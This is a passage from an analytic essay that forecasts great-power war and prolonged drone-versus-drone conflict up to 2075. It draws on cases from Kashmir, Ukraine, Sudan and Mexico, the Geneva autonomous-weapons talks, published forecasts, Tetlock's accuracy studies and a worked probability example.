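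The paradox holds only if leaders expect small fights to stay small. Suppose each side would lose 1 unit in a drone clash and 200 more in a nuclear exchange. If leaders see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clash will turn nuclear, the combined expected loss is 2.4, and misjudging the odds of winning by 3 percentage points is enough to cause fighting. If they see a 1 in 10 chance, the combined expected loss is 42, and they have a strong reason to settle.

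Permanent machine conflict between nuclear powers is dangerous because even a tiny chance of escalation in each clash adds up over thousands of clashes. The conflict could eventually become the great-power war it was supposed to replace.

The statistical evidence for the paradox is disputed. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely than other pairs to fight wars, but more likely to have smaller clashes. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used different methods and found that neither difference was statistically significant. There have been few pairs of nuclear-armed states, so the result depends heavily on how researchers treat a handful of cases.

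India and Pakistan are the usual example, but Paul Kapur, who studies South Asian security, explains their clashes almost the opposite way. He argues that Pakistan has been willing to challenge India because the risk that a small fight might become nuclear discourages India from using its stronger army. On his view, making nuclear war less likely could lead to fewer small clashes.

India and Pakistan fought the first large drone battle between nuclear-armed states in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan with missiles and crewed aircraft, and Pakistan shot down some Indian jets. India then accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones.

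This supports the view that nuclear-armed states will fight each other in limited ways. But the drones did not keep the clash small. Within two days, the two sides were firing missiles at each other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, four days after the fighting began. The two governments acknowledged fewer than 100 deaths among their own people, most of them from shelling, missiles and air strikes.

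### Drones that kill people

The main objection to the forecast is that armies mostly use drones to kill people. In Ukraine, drones have become the deadliest weapon on the front. Both sides also use drones to destroy other drones, but they do so to protect their own people or to reach the enemy's.

The drone war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenians and Azerbaijanis both claimed, was also deadly and decisive. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian tanks and artillery. About 7,000 soldiers died in 44 days, and Azerbaijan won.

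Drones have added to the violence in Sudan's war without replacing human fighters. The army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023, and both obtained drones from abroad that let them hit cities far behind the front. A drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher in September 2025 killed more than 70 people. The following month, the Rapid Support Forces captured the city and their fighters massacred civilians with guns.

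Mexican cartels have adopted drones quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. At that pace, the full year would have had about 520, a hundred times as many as 2020. But Mexico had about 30,000 murders a year in this period, so drones were still a minor weapon. The cartels have already fought for decades and could fight for decades more, but they have fought mostly with guns.

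None of these conflicts meets the definition of machine conflict. Some were open wars, and in all of them people chose most of the targets. There is reason to expect the same of future conflicts. An enemy that loses ten drones can buy ten more, but it needs months to replace a skilled crew, so a commander who is trying to win will aim at people whenever possible.

Machines will mainly fight each other only where both sides want to avoid killing people. Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest they might want this because a death crosses a clear line and sharply increases the demand for retaliation. In 2024 Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos said that a Chinese act that deliberately killed a Filipino in the South China Sea would be very close to an act of war. A few weeks later a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash with the Chinese coast guard, and neither side escalated.

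The sea is the most likely setting for such a conflict because uncrewed boats and submarines can meet there with no civilians nearby. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. If both sides sent hundreds of such machines and began to disable or sink each other's, the result would be close to the conflict the forecast describes. It would also be easy to stop, since either government could withdraw its machines without giving up any land.

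### How small wars could spread

Smaller wars can also raise the odds of a great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues describe how with two simple models. One follows a single war step by step and multiplies four factors:

- the rate at which small wars occur
- the chance that great powers get involved on opposite sides
- the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate
- the chance that nobody manages to defuse it

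They assess these factors qualitatively, but invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose one small war begins each year, 20% of these wars draw in great powers on opposite sides, 10% of those create serious pressure to escalate, and diplomats defuse 95% of the resulting crises. The chance of a great-power war is then 0.1% a year, or nearly 5% over 49 years. If diplomats defuse only 90% of the crises, the 49-year risk rises to about 9%. Doubling the number of small wars would have the same effect.

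The other model covers the general state of relations between great powers. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by a factor for how much small wars raise the risk. A factor of 1 means they have no effect, and 1.5 means they raise the risk by half. AI could increase the factor by making it easier to fake a video of an atrocity, for instance, or reduce it by helping governments detect fakes.

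The strongest objection is that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War produced no war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was high but was managed by leaders who had hours to decide and established ways to talk to each other. They point out that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. AI-enabled weapons could leave less time to check an alarm and might attack a great power's forces by mistake.

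False alarms show that the Cold War was dangerous, but not that proxy wars caused the danger. The lack of any superpower war also doesn't show that the risk from proxy wars was negligible. If there were 50 proxy wars and each had a 6% chance of causing a superpower war, the chance of none would still be about 5%. And if Korea counts as a great-power war, at least one local war did grow into one.

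Kempkey and colleagues also mention that proxies can prevent escalation, because they let a great power pursue limited aims and deny involvement. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine for eight years, and its crisis with NATO became much worse when Russia sent in its own army in 2022.

The claim that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time is less convincing, because in the war of 1971 the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China backed Pakistan. That war did not spread, so rival patrons do not automatically turn a regional war into a larger one.

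The claim made with the most confidence is that small wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. In 2024, a Ukrainian system called Avengers used AI to spot about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone video. It is much less certain that this makes a great-power war more likely, because cheap drones may favour defenders and arms races do not always end in war.

Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the total risk of great-power war, so readers cannot tell what share of it comes from small wars. They also treat each path separately. If the paths reinforce each other, the real danger is greater than their models suggest. But the spread of AI appears in several paths, so adding up their risks could count the same danger twice.

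Kempkey and colleagues also consider terrorism and loss of control over AI. Fighters can bring home skills they couldn't learn from a chatbot, and Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Cartel drone attacks began rising before those reports. A government worn down by a long war might also hand decisions to AI systems it doesn't understand well. Kempkey and colleagues call this their most speculative argument. The argument would apply especially to a machine conflict that lasted decades, since both sides would have years to get used to leaving decisions to software.

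### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty could restrict the weapons that machine conflict requires, but governments have discussed one for more than ten years without agreeing to negotiate it. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva ended without a mandate for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the legal news service Jurist. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law is enough.

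The members did agree to have a group of experts draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a significant step forward, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down. Campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the United States and Russia, two of the countries most likely to use the weapons, unless they joined.

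Enforcement would be difficult too. An inspector might be unable to tell from the outside whether a drone needs a human to approve its attacks, and a software update could change that overnight. Armed groups would not sign the agreement.

A treaty could also make machine conflict more likely, depending on what it bans. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict other kinds. If states adopted and obeyed these rules, their autonomous weapons could still attack drones, crewless boats and other equipment. Fewer people would die, which is the purpose of the ban, but governments would also have a legal way to let their machines fight each other.

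## Turning the evidence into probabilities and signs to watch

Because machine conflict can accompany either peace or war between great powers, a forecaster needs two yes-or-no questions to cover every case: whether great powers fight each other before the end of 2075, and whether any machine conflict lasts twenty years by then. Together they give four combinations, and exactly one will come true:

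- no great-power war and no permanent machine conflict
- permanent machine conflict without a great-power war
- a great-power war without permanent machine conflict
- both, in either order

The probabilities of these four combinations must add up to 100%. A forecast of 60% for peace and 20% for machine conflict is incomplete, because the chance of both could be anything from zero to 20%. Adding a third yes-or-no question, whether soldiers become obsolete, would split each combination in two.

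### Published estimates

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives the most fully explained estimate of great-power war, about 30% before 2050. Many of the other estimates come from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts and gives more weight to those with good records. In September 2026 its forecasters gave 22% to the site's own question, *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* They had also forecast two questions written by users. In November 2025 they gave 15% to TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) and 13.5% to Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021).

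Another way to estimate these probabilities is to survey experts. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, polled 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. 80,000 Hours cites an older survey of 50 experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century.

| Source | What counts | Asked | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
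| 80,000 Hours | At least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with the US, China, Russia or India on each side | 2023 | Before 2050 | About 30% |
| Metaculus | Over 10 million deaths, in a war between countries with over 30% of world output or half its people | September 2026 | Before 2050 | 22% |
| TomL | US–China war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | November 2025 | Before 2035 | 15% |
| Stevens | US–Russia war with at least 1,000 battle deaths | November 2025 | Before 2050 | 13.5% |
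| Metaculus | US–China fighting with at least 100 deaths | 2025 | Before 2050 | 49% |
| Aylward and colleagues | A world war, fought on several fronts among great powers | November–December 2025 | Ten years | 41% said yes |
| Project for the Study of the 21st Century | US–China conflict | 2015 | Twenty years | 10% (median) |

The Atlantic Council figure is the share of respondents who expected a world war, not the probability of one. Each person answered yes or no, and the news site IFLScience gives the exact split as 41.2% to 58.8%. If everyone had put the chance of a world war at 45%, they would all have answered no and the figure would have been zero. The sample also leaned American, with 231 US citizens, according to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). Only 22% of respondents expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon, so at least 19% must have expected a non-nuclear world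 war.

Forecasts of war depend heavily on how many deaths the question requires. Metaculus forecasters gave a 49% chance to US–China fighting that kills 100 people before 2050, but only 15% to a US–China war by then.

The forecast also depends on which countries count as great powers. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020) counted a war between any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets. In March 2023 the median forecast for such a war was 2048. Metaculus resolved the question in April 2024 and gave that month as the date, probably because new figures put Ukraine among the top ten spenders, which made Russia's invasion count as a great-power war. A later version defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and its median is 2045.

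80,000 Hours counts India as a great power, which raises its estimate. Forecasters gave a China–India war by 2035 a 12% chance, compared with 2% for the China–Russia war in Havlickova's (2021) question. But 80,000 Hours' starting rate of two wars a century lowers its estimate, because that rate covers only "general wars", which by one common definition involve at least two-thirds of the great powers. The forecast includes much smaller wars, which have been more common.

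Some of the Metaculus forecasts are inconsistent. Forecasters gave a US–China war a 15% chance by 2035 and the same chance by 2050, which implies no added risk after 2035. The world-war forecast also looks too high beside the others. If the chances of a US–China and a US–Russia war before 2050 are 15% and 13.5%, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is about 26%. A world war would almost have to include one of them. A 22% chance of world war then implies that about five in six US–China or US–Russia wars would kill more than 10 million people, although most past wars were far smaller. Different people answered each question, and few had reason to check one answer against another.

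Opinions also change quickly. Metaculus's world-war forecast was 25% at an earlier reading, in June 2026. The US–Russia forecast fell from 20% in June 2023 to 13.5% in November 2025. In the Atlantic Council's surveys, the share of experts who expected no nuclear use within ten years rose from 52% to 78% in one year, while the share who expected a world war hardly changed from the 40% in *Welcome to 2035* (2025).

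None of these forecasts extends to 2075. The 80,000 Hours estimate is 30% before 2050. If the yearly risk behind it stayed constant, the risk for 2027 to 2075 would be about 48%.

### How well long-range forecasts have done

Nobody has scored fifty-year forecasts of great-power war. The nearest evidence is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. His team checked the answers in 2022.

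Each forecast's score is the squared gap between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. Accuracy was lower for forecasts further into the future, and it fell about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

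Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. War is probably more like border changes than bomb programmes, because armies often move borders. A specialist's forecast for 2075 therefore deserves little more trust than a well-informed outsider's. Averaging forecasts helped most at 25 years, which is a reason to combine several independent estimates of great-power war instead of relying on the most impressive forecaster.

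Tetlock's 1997 group also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 25 years. The average estimate was 11% among specialists and 18% among the others. No one used them, so the specialists scored better, but a single bomb would have reversed the ranking, because forecasters who give low odds of disaster score well only until one happens.

### A worked example to 2075

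All the inputs in this example are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

The historical record gives a starting estimate of roughly a 32% chance of great-power war in 50 years, or about 0.8 wars a century. This estimate weighs the peace since 1945 against the more violent century before it.

The next question is whether one great power will get so far ahead in AI that its rivals expect to lose the ability to resist it. We will suppose the chance of this is 30%.

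The next step is to adjust the starting rate for the mechanisms that seem sound. Cheaper fighting and machine-speed accidents raise it by a fifth, whether or not anyone gains a large lead. Inspections and crisis agreements lower it by a tenth if nobody gains such a lead, while the fear of being overtaken triples it for ten years if somebody does. Nuclear deterrence gets no adjustment because it probably helped produce the long peace, which already lowered the starting rate.

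| Step | No large AI lead | Large AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this branch | 70% | 30% |
| Starting rate per century | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cheaper fighting and faster accidents | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Inspections and crisis agreements | × 0.9 | No change |
| Fear of being overtaken | No change | × 3 for ten years |
| Expected number of wars, 2027–2075 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Chance of at least one war | 35% | 48% |
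| Contribution to the total | 24% | 15% |

The two contributions add up to a 39% chance of great-power war, which leaves 61% for peace.

The tripling is a guess, but a Metaculus question provides a rough check. *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* once stood at 10%, with 36 forecasters, and later at 8%, which is about 1.7% a year over five years. The 22% forecast for the years before 2050 works out at about 1.1% a year. If the Metaculus question counts only wars after AGI arrives, these forecasters expect AGI to raise the yearly risk by a little over half. A 30% chance of tripling the risk would raise it by about the same amount on average.

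If two true machine conflicts begin by 2055 and each has a 10% chance of ending in any year, the chance that at least one lasts twenty years is about 23%. The same rivalries could contribute to both great-power war and machine conflict, so the example sets this chance at 20% if the great powers stay at peace and 25% if they do not.

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| No great-power war, no permanent machine conflict | 49% |
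| Permanent machine conflict only | 12% |
| Great-power war only | 29% |
| Both | 10% |

Permanent machine conflict gets 22% in total, and a bit less than half of that comes with a great-power war.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Chance of great-power war |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Starting rate of 0.5 wars a century | 26% |
| Starting rate of 2 wars a century | 70% |
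| Chance of a large AI lead is 60% | 43% |
| A large AI lead causes no extra fear | 35% |
| A large AI lead raises the rate tenfold for ten years | 46% |

The forecast depends far more on the starting rate than on the assumptions about AI. Doubling the chance of a large lead adds only four percentage points, while switching between two defensible readings of the past can add more than forty. Two people who disagree about the AI race should therefore first check whether they started from the same reading of the past. AI would dominate the forecast, as in the tenfold row, only if leaders were very frightened for a long time and acted on that fear.

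### Signs to watch

A forecaster should choose signs and thresholds in advance, since almost any news can seem to confirm a forecast afterwards. The thresholds below are also judgment calls, but outsiders could check whether most of them have been met.

| Sign | Threshold | Outcome favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry in an army with many robots | A great power with at least 100,000 ground robots halves its infantry in ten years without cutting its defence budget | Obsolete soldiers |
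| Drones per operator | Each operator in a brigade directs at least 20 attack drones at once during a month of combat | Obsolete soldiers |
| Submarine detection | A navy follows a quiet submarine across open ocean for 30 days, in three trials that outsiders confirm | Great-power war |
| AI agreement | American and Chinese inspectors check each other's largest data centres for two years running | Peace between great powers |
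| Automated retaliation | A great power's law or published doctrine lets a machine order a nuclear strike | Great-power war |
| No first use | China officially drops its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and does not retract this within a week | Great-power war |
| Deadly incidents | A clash between American and Chinese forces kills at least ten service members | Great-power war |
| AI lead | Independent testers find the best American and Chinese models at least two years apart, two years running | Great-power war, mainly in the following decade |
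| Conflicts between states | Uppsala's researchers count at least eight every year until 2031 | Great-power war, slightly |
| Clashes between machines | Two rivals destroy at least 100 of each other's uncrewed craft a year for five years, with fewer than 25 deaths a year | Permanent machine conflict |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | The United States, China and Russia ratify a ban on attacking people but not machines | Permanent machine conflict |

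Some of these have published odds. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked Metaculus's most accurate forecasters about the years up to 2028. The forecasters gave a 5% chance that China would abandon its nuclear policy of no first use, and a 19% chance of an air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces with military casualties. Such an incident would be a weak sign by itself. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died after his jet collided with an American spy plane, and the two governments settled the matter within weeks.

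The signs that matter most may stay secret. The same forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would build a neural network into an essential part of its nuclear command by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. They gave a 15% chance for China. One of them thought China was 70% likely to do it, but that the public was only 15% likely to find out if it did, for a combined chance of about 11%. On that estimate, a lack of public reports is almost no evidence that China has not done it.

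Even public events can be hard to judge. Twenty Indian soldiers died when Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan Valley in 2020, but Wehsener's forecasters could not agree from public information whether China had crossed the line of control.

### Common errors in combining evidence

The easiest mistake is to count one cause twice. Someone who starts with the low rate of war since 1945 and then halves it because of nuclear weapons has probably counted their effect twice. The same mistake can also make an estimate too high. A forecaster who raises the odds of war separately for small wars, arms races and accidents may be counting the spread of AI three times.

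Vivid stories also seem more likely than they are, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose a story of war has five steps: one state takes the lead in AI, its rival notices, sabotage fails, missiles hit the data centres, and the attacked state strikes back. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a 17% chance. The overall chance of war would be higher, because war could also start in other ways.

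Scenarios are especially easy to misread as forecasts. *AI Futures*, by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, describes three futures called Dark Ages, Walled Gardens and Renaissance. GESDA calls them "deliberately extreme" and chose them from thousands of possibilities to start a discussion. It gave them no probabilities, so the report provides no basis for assigning each a one-in-three chance.

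People also misjudge how risk builds up over time. A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century, whereas adding the yearly risks would give 100% and averaging them would give 1%. Most of the people Tetlock and colleagues studied raised their estimates too little for longer periods. In 1997 the non-specialists gave nuclear use an average chance of 13% within ten years and 42% within a hundred, but a constant risk of 13% a decade would reach 75% in a century. They may have expected the world to become safer, but more likely they stayed too close to their first estimate.

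Finally, some forecasters never update their estimates. Suppose someone who puts the chance of great-power war at 39% learns that China has dropped its policy of no first use of nuclear weapons, and thinks this is twice as likely in a world heading for war as in one that is not. The odds of war rise from 39 to 61 to 78 to 61, which is a probability of 56%. If China then automates its retaliation for the same reason, the forecaster should not double the odds again, because the second sign adds little evidence to the first.

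Years without a great-power war are also evidence. If none has begun by the end of 2050, 25 of the 49 years in the worked example will remain, and its forecast should fall from 39% to about 20%, even if nothing else has changed.
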